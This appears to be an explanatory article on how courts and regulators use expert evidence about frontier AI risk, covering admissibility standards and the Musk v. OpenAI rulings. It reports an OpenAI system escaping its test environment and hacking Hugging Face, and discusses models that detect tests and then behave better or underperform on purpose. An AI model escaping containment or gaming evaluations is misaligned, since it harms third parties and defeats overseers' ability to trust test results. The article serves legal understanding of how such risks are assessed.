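# Expert witnesses and court-appointed experts in assessing frontier AI risk

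## What do experts do in a court case or a regulatory decision about AI?

An expert witness may give opinions as well as facts because of their special knowledge. Courts have long used expert witnesses to explain medicine, engineering and accounting. They now need them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit concerns an incident in July, when an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Florida's attorney general had asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval. Few judges or jurors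 know enough to settle disputes like these on their own. Regulators face much the same difficulty when deciding whether a model is safe enough, although they can hire their own specialists.

### Witnesses, judges and fact-finders

An ordinary witness, or witness of fact, tells the court what he or she saw, heard or did. In US federal courts, such a witness cannot give opinions based on scientific, technical or specialised knowledge, according to the National Institute of Justice's guidance on Rule 701. Experts can give these opinions without having seen the events themselves. They may rely on records, test results and other people's reports, if specialists in their field reasonably rely on such material.

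An OpenAI engineer who read the system logs during the Hugging Face attack can tell the court what the logs contained. The court would want an expert's opinion on whether the test environment fell below what a competent security team would have built. The same engineer might qualify as an expert, and could then give both factual evidence and expert opinion. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (National Academies, 2025), a chapter of the reference manual for US judges, suggests as a rule of thumb that a court needs an expert when an untrained person could not decide the issue intelligently without a specialist's help.

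The judge then decides whether the expert's opinion is admissible, meaning whether it may be considered at all. Federal judges do this under Rule 702 and the Daubert test, a list of questions about whether the expert's method is reliable. If the opinion is admitted, the fact-finder (the jury, or the judge if there is no jury) separately decides how much weight it deserves and whether it is right.

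In a case about a burnt cabin, a fire investigator concluded that a pilot light had ignited vapours from a freshly stained deck. Both sides accepted the investigator's qualifications and method, but the trial judge excluded the opinion as speculative and inconsistent with eyewitness accounts. The federal appeals court for the western states reversed because the judge, in deciding whether to admit the opinion, had weighed it against those accounts, which was the fact-finder's job. An admitted opinion may therefore still be wrong, and a court may properly hear two experts who contradict each other.

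When there is no jury, the judge makes both decisions. Some appeals courts let that judge apply the admissibility rules more loosely, reasoning that a judge can discount weak testimony without help. The National Academies chapter also cites an appeals court that doubts this. This matters for AI because judges, not juries, decide whether to issue an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. California and Florida also filed in their own state courts, where state rules of evidence apply rather than federal ones.

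### Who supplies the expertise

Experts hired by one side are the most familiar kind, but judges and regulators also get specialist knowledge in other ways. *Counsel Courts Keep* (Hartman and Krevans, 2013) describes the neutral experts available to US federal judges. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 35* sets out the rules on experts for civil courts in England and Wales.

| Source of expertise | Role | Who chooses | Who pays | Cross-examination |
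|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party expert | Gives opinion evidence for one side | That side | That side | Yes, by the opponent |
| Court-appointed expert | Reports or testifies independently of both sides (Rule 706 in US federal courts) | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | In civil cases the parties, in shares the judge sets | Yes, by any party |
| Single joint expert | Reports for two or more parties at once (England and Wales) | The parties, or the court if they disagree | The parties, each normally liable for the whole fee | Rarely; the parties send written questions |
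| Technical adviser | Explains the technology to the judge and gives no evidence | The judge | No federal rule makes the parties pay | No |
| Special master | Runs part of a case or makes findings for the judge to review (US) | The judge, after hearing the parties | Usually the parties | No; the parties file objections |
| Assessor | Advises the judge on a specialist matter (England and Wales) | The court | Usually the parties, as part of the costs of the case | No; the parties see any pre-trial report |
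| Author of an amicus brief | Files written argument as an outside "friend of the court" | Volunteers, usually with the parties' consent or the court's leave | The author or a sponsoring organisation | No |
| Agency advisory panel | Gives a regulator outside advice | The agency | The agency | Not usually |

In England, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the person who pays, and every report must end with a statement that the expert has complied with this duty. The parties need the court's permission to call an expert, and the judge can tell the two sides to share one. *Joint Single Experts*, in the Litigation Letter, summarises a medical negligence case in which the Court of Appeal said that a joint expert's report should normally stand as the evidence, without cross-examination. This is a sensible saving where competent specialists would mostly agree, but specialists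 differ so widely about AI risk that the choice of joint expert could largely determine the answer.

Technical advisers talk to the judge in private, so the parties cannot correct a mistake they never hear. One federal appeals court called appointing an adviser "a near-to-last resort", fit only for problems of unusual difficulty and complexity. A judge also cannot simply hand a hard technical dispute to somebody else. In 1998 an appeals court took the government's case over Microsoft's bundling of its web browser away from a special master. The court doubted that complexity could justify such a referral and suggested a court-appointed expert instead, because both sides could cross-examine one. Special masters are mostly lawyers, and Hartman and Krevans cite a study of patent cases in which the masters' technical training often stopped at a bachelor's degree.

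### Three decisions and their standards of proof

Expertise on AI feeds into three kinds of decision, and each has its own standard of proof.

In a liability case, somebody has already suffered harm and wants the developer to pay for it. Florida's original suit of June 2026 is partly a liability case, with claims that include negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. The claimant must prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not. English courts call this the balance of probabilities. A criminal prosecution would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Federal judges also use "more likely than not" when they decide whether to admit expert evidence, but they apply it to the reliability of the expert's work. A jury can still reject the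 expert's conclusion after the judge has found the work reliable.

An injunction governs future conduct. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices (and to give up profits from them). Florida wants a temporary order before any trial. To get a preliminary injunction in federal court, a claimant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that the order would serve the public interest. State courts use similar tests, and some statutes relax the irreparable harm requirement when a public official brings the case. For a preliminary order, the claimant does not have to prove its whole case, and the judge often works from written statements and an incomplete record. To get a permanent injunction after a full trial, the claimant must prove the underlying facts to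 the ordinary civil standard.

The third decision is whether to allow a model to be trained or released, and a regulator usually makes it. Each licensing statute sets its own standard of proof. US drug law, for example, requires a manufacturer to supply "substantial evidence" that a new medicine works before anyone may sell it. If someone challenges the regulator's decision, a US court will ordinarily review whether the agency reasoned properly from the record before it, rather than decide the scientific question afresh.

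The burden of proof matters at least as much as the standard. In a lawsuit, the accuser has to prove danger, so the developer wins if the experts leave the question open. Under a typical licensing scheme, the applicant has to prove safety, so the same open question means no licence. In its motion, Florida asks the judge to make OpenAI obtain independent approval for new models while the case runs, which would bring something like the licensing burden into a lawsuit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly accepted a similar burden, telling the UN Security Council in September that the company "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that humans can keep them under control.

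### The hazards in dispute

Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. The Hugging Face incident was a cyberattack, but it belongs mainly under loss of control because nobody had asked the AI system to carry it out. Another hazard is harm to users and the people around them. Before California filed its suit, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over such harms, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people towards suicide or violence.

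One case can involve several of these at once. WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) describes a Florida motion that covers escaped AI agents, suicides and a mass shooting at Florida State University. Police say the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT beforehand about weapons and where on campus to find the most victims. OpenAI has said that its product responded to questions and did not encourage him. A security engineer can help with the agents and a psychiatrist with the suicides, but neither is obviously qualified to speak about the other's subject or about whether a future model might permanently escape human control.

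This is hard for a court, first because there are few past cases to count. When a federal appeals court approved a program for analysing mixed DNA samples, it could cite more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and laboratory tests in which the program correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1% of the time. No comparable evidence exists for catastrophic loss of control, which has not happened. Lesser incidents are also hard to count. California's attorney general puts OpenAI's losses of control during testing at 80 or more, while Tom's Hardware mentions tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic are reportedly investigating. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as an incident, and a court can't calculate a rate from either figure without also knowing how many test runs had no incident.

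AI systems also change faster than litigation moves. The *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) warns judges that "the field will change before this reference guide goes to print", and advises courts to examine each system on its own facts rather than simply rely on precedent. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. An expert who tests its models a year later may therefore be testing a quite different system from the one that attacked Hugging Face, unless the company has kept the old version and lets the expert use it.

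Developers hold most of the evidence. In a complaint excerpted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report and commissioned a separate independent one. No court has yet tested either account. US litigants can demand documents from each other, and an English judge can order the better-informed party to write down what it knows and hand it over. But an outside expert who gets the logs late or incomplete will give a weaker opinion than the developer's own staff could, and a fact-finder may wrongly conclude that the case itself is weak.

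### A worked example

Suppose a criminal gang shuts down a hospital's computers. Police find chat logs in which a gang member asked a commercial AI model for help with the break-in, and the hospital sues the model's developer for negligence.

Much of the case can be proved without an AI expert. Account records show who used the model and when, and the logs show what the gang member typed and how the model responded. Documents and employees can establish what the developer told customers about its safeguards, and whether anyone at the company had warned that they were weak. The hospital's staff can say how long the shutdown lasted.

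The logs alone can't establish how the model usually behaves, because they record one conversation and a model can respond differently to the same request on another occasion. To show that the safeguards were poor, and that the gang did not just get lucky, an expert would have to put similar requests to the same version of the model many times and report how often it complied. A computer forensics expert might also have to establish that the gang used the model's output at all.

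The court also needs an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done. The expert can describe the tests and monitoring that competent companies used at the time, what they cost and what they would probably have caught. The jury decides whether this developer fell short. California makes this type of claim when its attorney general's office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Engineers can tell the court which weaknesses the profession knew about, but they cannot decide how much foresight the law demands.

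The remaining question is whether the harm would have happened anyway. An expert might address it with a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, by comparing people who attempt a similar break-in with and without the model. If 30 in 100 succeed without it and 50 in 100 succeed with it, the model accounts for 20 of every 50 successes, or 40%. On those figures, this gang would more likely than not have succeeded unaided, so the hospital fails the usual test of causation even though the model made such attacks considerably more likely to succeed. If 70 in 100 succeed with the model, it accounts for 40 of every 70 successes, about 57%, and the hospital meets the test. This calculation assumes that the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, and that the people in the evaluation resemble the gang. The developer's expert would probably challenge the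 second assumption first. Some courts also ask a looser question, whether the model was a substantial factor in the harm, and the percentages are less decisive for that question.

If the state sought an injunction over the same attack, the old chat logs would matter less. The state's experts would have to predict how the developer's current model will behave with its current safeguards. In a licensing decision, experts might have to make that prediction about a model that the developer hasn't finished training.

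## How does a judge decide whether an expert on AI risk may be heard?

An expert who wants to make predictions like these in a US court must first satisfy the judge that the predictions rest on a sound method. Courts developed this test over a century, mainly in cases about lie detectors, drugs, industrial chemicals and tyres, and judges now have to adapt it to AI.

### From Frye to Rule 702

In 1923 James Frye, convicted of murder in Washington DC, argued on appeal that the jury should have heard from an expert who had given him an early lie-detector test that measured blood pressure. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that the expert should not testify, because the technique had not gained general acceptance in its field. Under the Frye test, a judge mostly needs to find out what specialists think of a technique. With AI risk, the judge would first have to decide which specialists'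 views count, since machine-learning engineers, computer security researchers and professional forecasters might well disagree about whether a given safety test is any good.

The Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in the federal courts in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). Two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and an unpublished reanalysis of older patient data. The Court told trial judges to decide whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid. It suggested they consider whether the theory or method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. When the case returned to the appeals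 court, the judges excluded the families' experts again.

In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts pointed to tumours in infant mice, but the mice had a different type of cancer and had received far larger doses. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. An AI expert faces the same difficulty when arguing that because a model deleted files in an artificial test, its successors could disable a power grid. The Court also told appeals courts to defer to the trial judge on these rulings, so two judges could rule differently on the same AI expert and both rulings could be upheld.

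Many of the people who know most about AI safety rely more on experience than on published experiments. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Supreme Court said that a judge's duty to check reliability covers every expert, including those who rely on practical skill. An engineer had inspected a burst tyre by sight and touch, and blamed a manufacturing defect because the tyre did not clearly show at least two of four signs of misuse. Nobody doubted the engineer's qualifications, but nothing showed that other tyre specialists used the two-sign rule, and the Court upheld the decision to exclude the testimony.

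The modern Rule 702 grew out of these three Supreme Court cases, according to the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules*. The latest version took effect on 1 December 2023. Under the text in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, the party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the fact-finder, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case.

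The burden already existed in theory. But the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules, explains that many courts had treated the requirements as questions about how much weight to give the testimony, and left them to the jury. The committee worked on the change for six years, according to its reporter in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). It also wanted to stop experts from overstating results. A draft note quoted in Team Evidence's *2023 Amendment* warns forensic experts against claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty". An AI expert who has tested one model in one setting may report the result, but would need more evidence before telling a jury that the developer's future models will escape control.

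### Engilis and the missing step

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that reinstated the fire investigator in the cabin case, applied the amended rule in 2025 in a suit by a man who blamed Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for his leukaemia. His expert used differential etiology, listing the possible causes of the disease, including obesity, and ruling them out one at a time. According to Product Law Perspective (2025), a product-liability blog, the expert conceded under questioning that he had not examined the man and could not say whether the man was obese. The expert then argued from his clinical experience that obesity does not contribute to this cancer, although some medical literature reports an association. The trial judge excluded the opinion and, since the man had no other expert on causation, gave judgment for Monsanto without a trial.

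The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*. The court staff's summary of the opinion states that there is "no presumption in favor of admission". This was at least a change of tone. The trial judge in the Roundup cases had once called the Ninth Circuit "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions" than other circuits, according to *Clearing the Weeds*, a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

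Engilis is consistent with the cabin case, even though the expert was excluded in one and allowed in the other. A judge may not exclude an opinion merely because other evidence contradicts it, but must now check that the expert has adequate support for each step. In the hospital example, an expert who blamed the AI model for the break-in without checking whether the gang had also used a rival company's model would have much the same problem as the doctor in Engilis.

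Federal judges in California still admit some adventurous expert opinions. In March 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited Engilis in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) but found that Musk's damages expert had adequately explained an estimate that 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk's contributions. The judge said the issue was whether the method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with the figure.

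### The state rules that govern the OpenAI suits

In California's suit against OpenAI, the state judge's main authority is Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California (2012), and neither Daubert nor Engilis is binding. In Sargon, a small dental implant company with a yearly profit of about $101,000 claimed that a breach of contract had kept it from becoming a world leader and cost it between $200 million and more than $1 billion. The California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the company's expert. Under Sargon, a judge excludes an opinion if experts could not reasonably rely on the material behind it, if that material does not support the reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. A forecast of what an AI company's models will do in five years clearly resembles the dental company's profit forecast.

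California has also kept a version of Frye for new scientific techniques. In People v. Kelly (1976), prosecutors had used "voiceprints" to identify a caller, and the only witness who testified that scientists accepted the technique was a police officer who had built a career on it. The court wanted a more impartial witness. Under Kelly, the party offering a new technique must show that scientists generally accept it, that the witness testifying to that acceptance is qualified, and that the tester followed correct procedures in the case. Courts do not apply Kelly to ordinary expert opinion, but they could easily apply it to an automated test that reduces a model's dangerousness to a score. The company that designed the test would be a poor choice of witness on whether others accept it.

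Florida used Frye for decades. Its legislature adopted the Daubert test in 2013, the state supreme court rejected that change in 2018, and the court then adopted Daubert itself in May 2019. The courts in the two OpenAI suits could therefore rule differently on the same expert. Testimony based on a new evaluation with excellent validation results but few users might be admitted in Florida and excluded under Kelly in California.

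English judges rely less on a preliminary reliability test. Under Part 35, they limit expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires, and the expert's overriding duty to the court is meant to restrain exaggeration. In Kennedy v Cordia (2016), a Scottish appeal, the UK Supreme Court said that a reliable body of knowledge or experience must underlie an expert's evidence. But in a civil trial without a jury, an English judge will often hear an expert whose evidence is doubtful and give it little weight. The duty to the court also doesn't prevent an honest expert from being wrong about whether a new AI test works.

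### Five kinds of AI evidence

The table applies the Daubert factors and Joiner's question about the gap to evidence that parties are likely to offer about frontier AI. A red-team finding comes from specialists deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or to get round its safeguards. An incident record documents something that went wrong in testing or in use. An elicited probability comes from expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining numbers from experts where data are scarce.

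| Evidence | Can others test it? | Peer review | Error rate | Standards | General acceptance | Gap between data and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Yes, on the same model version | Some public tests; fewer company tests | Partly calculable | Vary between testers | Wide use by developers and governments | From test tasks to real harm |
| Red-team finding | Yes, if others can repeat the attack | Uncommon | Usually none | Few; much depends on skill | Good for finding faults, poor for proving their absence | From "it can fail" to "it often fails" |
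| Incident record | Yes, against the original logs | Rarely relevant | Number of missed incidents unknown | No common definition of an incident | Normal as evidence of fact | From the old system to the current one |
| Safety case | Its separate claims, often; the whole, hardly | Uncommon | None for the argument as a whole | Mature in some older industries, new in AI | Familiar format; content disputed | At every inference |
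| Elicited probability of catastrophe | Not for an event that has never happened | Some published surveys | Unknown for this question | Procedures exist | Experts disagree widely | From opinions to a fact about the world |

Testimony based on a capability evaluation is the most likely to be admitted. Another expert can rerun the evaluation if the first recorded the model version, the instructions, the software tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the method of marking. The judge will probably worry about the gap between the test results and the expert's conclusion, which was the problem in Joiner. A model that solves security exercises may still fail against a company network that people are monitoring. The with-and-without comparison in the hospital example narrows that gap considerably, if the break-in is realistic.

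A single red-team attack that other testers can repeat proves that the safeguards can fail, even without an error rate. A week of red-teaming that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the safeguards may be good or the team may have lacked skill. A red-teamer who also calls the safeguards unusually weak is relying on experience, as the tyre engineer in Kumho did. The committee's note to the 2000 version of Rule 702 requires such a witness to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis and how it applies to the facts.

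Incident records are mostly factual evidence, so hearsay is a bigger concern for them than Rule 702. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. In the Musk case, the judge excluded a Wall Street Journal article and a former OpenAI executive's social media posts as hearsay. A company's own statements are generally admissible against it, which helps a state that wants to use OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Expert opinion is needed to explain why an incident happened or to estimate how likely another one is.

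A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A judge can follow the argument step by step, which is an advantage, but as Engilis shows, this also exposes any step that lacks support. A 60-page case that depends on a monitoring system catching misbehaviour may be worth little to the court if its sponsor can't say how often the monitor misses it. When the Ninth Circuit reconsidered Daubert in 1995, it gave more credit to research that experts had done independently of litigation, so a safety case that the developer wrote before releasing the model is better evidence than one its lawyers commissioned after it was sued.

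Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe are the hardest evidence to defend as reliable. Nobody can check a 10% chance of human extinction against past extinctions, and an expert's accuracy on other forecasts may not carry over. The judge in the Musk case excluded one of computer scientist Stuart Russell's four opinions partly because it drew on other people's extinction probabilities. A survey in which many specialists gave worrying answers could still help to show that a developer knew of the concern, if its executives had read the survey, whether or not the numbers were accurate.

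### Models that suspect a test

Capability evaluations and red-team tests can mislead because an AI model can pick up signs that a situation is artificial, and may then behave better than usual or perform below its ability. Judges won't have met this problem in cases about drugs or DNA, since a blood sample is the same whether or not the laboratory is checking its equipment.

Some frontier models have written in their recorded reasoning that they might be in a test. Such a remark does not prove that the suspicion changed the model's behavior. But if most runs contain such remarks, testers have few runs without them for comparison.

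A numerical example shows the consequences for the error-rate factor. Suppose an expert runs 1,000 scenarios and the model misbehaves in none. If the true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The expert can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate under these test conditions is below about 0.3%. Now suppose that in 960 of the runs the model considered that it might be in a test. If only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test, the upper limit rises to about 7%. Even that is probably too low, because the 40 runs may be unusual in other ways and a model may suspect a test without saying so.

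The 0.3% accounts only for chance in the choice of runs. The model may also behave differently in use than in the test, and the expert cannot calculate that error or reduce it by running the same test more times. A better expert would compare test results with records from ordinary use, or vary how realistic the scenarios are and see whether the behaviour changes. The expert could also train a model with a known fault and measure how often the evaluation detects it, which gives something much closer to the error rate that judges consider under Daubert.

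A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly weakens claims that it is safe. If the model breaks out of a test environment, it has still shown that it can, although the developer may argue that it would not do so outside a test. If it behaves well, the developer's expert should say only that it behaved well in these tests. If the expert also says that it will behave well for customers, the amended Rule 702 requires the developer to justify that inference. Losing this evidence would hurt a licence applicant more than a defendant, because the applicant bears the burden of proof.

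### Machine output without an expert

AI systems also produce evidence about other AI systems. A developer might run 50,000 test conversations and have a second model mark each one as safe or unsafe. Rule 702 requires an expert who relies on those marks to show that the marking is reliable, but it does not clearly apply to an employee who reads out the total without knowing how the second model works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin describes the same gap in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), noting that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

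Proposed Federal Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output. The advisory committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft in May 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commentators objected that "machine-generated" could cover location data and surveillance footage. Others objected that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its redraft covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert, but would allow other proof in exceptional cases, such as convincing validation tests.

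Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at a committee hearing on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI output from the ordinary use of software. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

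The redraft's explanatory note suggests that judges ask whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to those of the case, whether others can reproduce its output, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether the opposing party has had access to it. Judges can already put these questions to any expert who relies on a model's scores.

### The judges' reference manual

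Federal judges who want neutral background usually turn to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center (the judiciary's research office) and the National Academies produce together. The fourth edition, the first update in about 15 years, appeared in December 2025. In its new chapter on AI, Baker and Hobart tell judges to ask what an AI system was designed for and whether the court is using it for that purpose, whether the fact-finder understands its limits, whether it is relevant and reliable, and whether an algorithm has in effect made a judicial decision.

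The question about purpose is useful for AI risk because many tests were designed to help customers compare models, not to measure danger. Otherwise the chapter is of limited use. It concentrates on AI as a source of evidence and as a tool for courts, especially bias, algorithms that predict human behaviour, and deepfakes. It cites AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, as the landmark for current machine learning. A judge deciding whether a test for loss of control is reliable will have to depend mostly on the general chapters and the parties' experts.

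The manual's neutrality was disputed almost immediately. On 29 January 2026, 27 Republican state attorneys general demanded that a new chapter on climate science be withdrawn, calling it advocacy. The Federal Judicial Center removed the chapter on 6 February and announced this in a one-sentence letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). The National Academies kept it online until 7 August, then took it down for an independent review. Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026) quotes their statement that the review is about the process and "not about the validity of climate science".

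Critics also objected to how the text was drafted. Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, describes emails that congressional investigators released in the autumn. The National Academies had first invited Michael Burger, a lawyer whose firm represents cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies. The Federal Judicial Center objected to the conflict of interest, and Burger agreed not to be an author but kept contributing to the drafts. Jessica Wentz, one of the named authors, has said that Burger wrote none of the text, but Heins (2026), in *An Old Climate Lawyers’ Legacy*, says the emails contradict her. The president of the National Academy of Sciences at the time said that judges and scientists, including anonymous peer reviewers, had reviewed the draft. Heins, also a critic, wrote in October that the independent review was still unpublished.

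A fuller chapter on frontier AI would raise the same problem, because many of the people who could write it work for AI developers, take money from them or campaign against them. Baker and Hobart are both legal academics at Syracuse University, so they largely avoid this conflict of interest, but judges still lack a specialist's account of how to test a frontier model.

### New science and strict judges

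Some sound science will fail these tests simply because it is new. AI safety researchers often publish on company websites or blogs, and by the time a journal has reviewed a paper, the developer may have withdrawn the model it describes. Few methods have had time to gain general acceptance. Exclusion also tends to hurt claimants more than defendants. The claimant in Engilis lost his whole case when the court excluded his expert.

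The Supreme Court accepted in Daubert that judges would sometimes keep real insights from juries, because a court has to settle a dispute once and fairly quickly, while scientists can revise their conclusions indefinitely. Judge Richard Posner wrote more bluntly, in a 1996 case about a nicotine patch and a heart attack, that law "lags science; it does not lead it". The Court also said in Daubert that publication is not essential, and a judge can admit an unpublished evaluation if the expert has described it fully and the other side has been able to rerun it. That requirement seems fair for most AI evidence, since it would exclude few careful capability evaluations and a jury loses little by not hearing a probability of extinction that nobody can check.

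The reply is weaker where the developer controls whether the model can be tested. An outside expert may have no error rate to report because the company refused access to the model or retired the version that caused the harm. Lowering the standard for that expert would let in bad work along with good. The judge can instead order the company to hand over the logs and allow supervised tests, and can postpone the ruling on admissibility until the expert has had time to run them.

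## How have courts treated testimony on catastrophic AI risk so far?

Two California trials in the first half of 2026 raised this question, although neither was about AI safety. In federal court in Oakland, Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the judge had to decide what Musk's AI expert could tell the jury about human extinction. In state court in San Francisco, a protester who had blockaded OpenAI's headquarters wanted to argue that the danger from AI excused her actions.

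### Musk's expert and his four opinions

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. His 2024 suit alleged that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned the charity into a business and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. As much as $134 billion was at stake, according to Local News Matters. Most of the experts dealt with charities and money. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists four professors on nonprofit practice and governance, one for Musk and three for OpenAI. Musk tried to cut OpenAI's three to one, arguing that they would repeat each other. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused because she had set time limits and neither side could dictate how the other used its time.

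Musk's only expert on AI itself was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Musk's lawyers argued that the founders had promised to develop a dangerous technology for the public's benefit, and a jury that saw no danger might not have understood why the promise mattered.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell altogether. Its motion called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in the same lawsuit, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. This is embarrassing for OpenAI but has little bearing on admissibility, because the statement gave no probability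 and Altman's agreement doesn't make Russell's opinion reliable.

The table lists Russell's opinions and the judge's ruling on each. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all tasks.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objections | Ruling of 25 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Irrelevant to the charity claims; unfairly prejudicial | Admitted |
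| Without investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | The same | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the safety risks | The same, and based only on Russell's "say-so" and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
| If the risks are not adequately addressed, they could become potentially catastrophic | The same, and speculative, because it cited extinction probabilities that Russell had not analysed | Excluded |

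### Why the judge excluded the opinion on catastrophe

Gonzalez Rogers, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, had no doubts about Russell's qualifications. OpenAI complained that he had offered no opinion on its own safety practices, but she thought general evidence about the technology's power and risks could still help a jury decide whether the company had breached its commitments by pursuing profit. She accepted Russell's experience in the field and his evidence of massive private investment in AI as support for his opinion on incentives, citing a 2010 case in which forty years in an industry was a sufficient basis for an expert to testify. Accepting that support was fairly generous after Engilis, which requires judges to check the support for each step. Another judge might have asked Russell to explain how a career in computer science showed him what motivates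 governments.

The opinion on catastrophe failed for two reasons. First, Russell's report cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at a hearing on 13 March that Russell did not adopt them as his own. Experts may rely on other people's work, but they must apply their own judgement to it. An expert who merely repeats it becomes, in a phrase the judge took from a criminal case, "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay". OpenAI could have cross-examined Russell about a number he had worked out himself, but it had no way to question an economist or a rival company's chief executive about a number he was only passing on.

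She applied similar reasoning to evidence that would have helped OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to the company's restructuring, but she excluded the documents showing this, partly because nobody from either office would be in court to answer questions. Her ruling on Russell therefore does not show special hostility to claims about AI risk.

Her second reason was Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it might lead jurors to decide on an improper ground, such as fear. OpenAI's lawyer had argued in March that the testimony might make jurors worry about themselves and their families. The jurors had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments as a charity. An estimate of the probability of human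 extinction would have been little help with that question, and a juror who believed it might well have wanted to stop OpenAI regardless of what the company had promised Musk.

The same order admitted another very contestable number, the damages expert's estimate of how much of OpenAI's value was due to Musk. The expert had calculated it himself, starting from Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before Musk left in 2018. OpenAI could challenge each step of that calculation in front of the jury, whereas nobody in the courtroom could explain how the extinction figures had been reached.

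### The disputed figure of 1 to 3%

The two sides disagreed about whether Russell had given his own estimate of the risk. At the March hearing, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had determined that AGI posed a 1 to 3% risk to humanity's existence in each year of a ten-year period. Musk's lawyers gave no figure and said Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that there was a risk. The judge's order does not mention the 1 to 3% figure.

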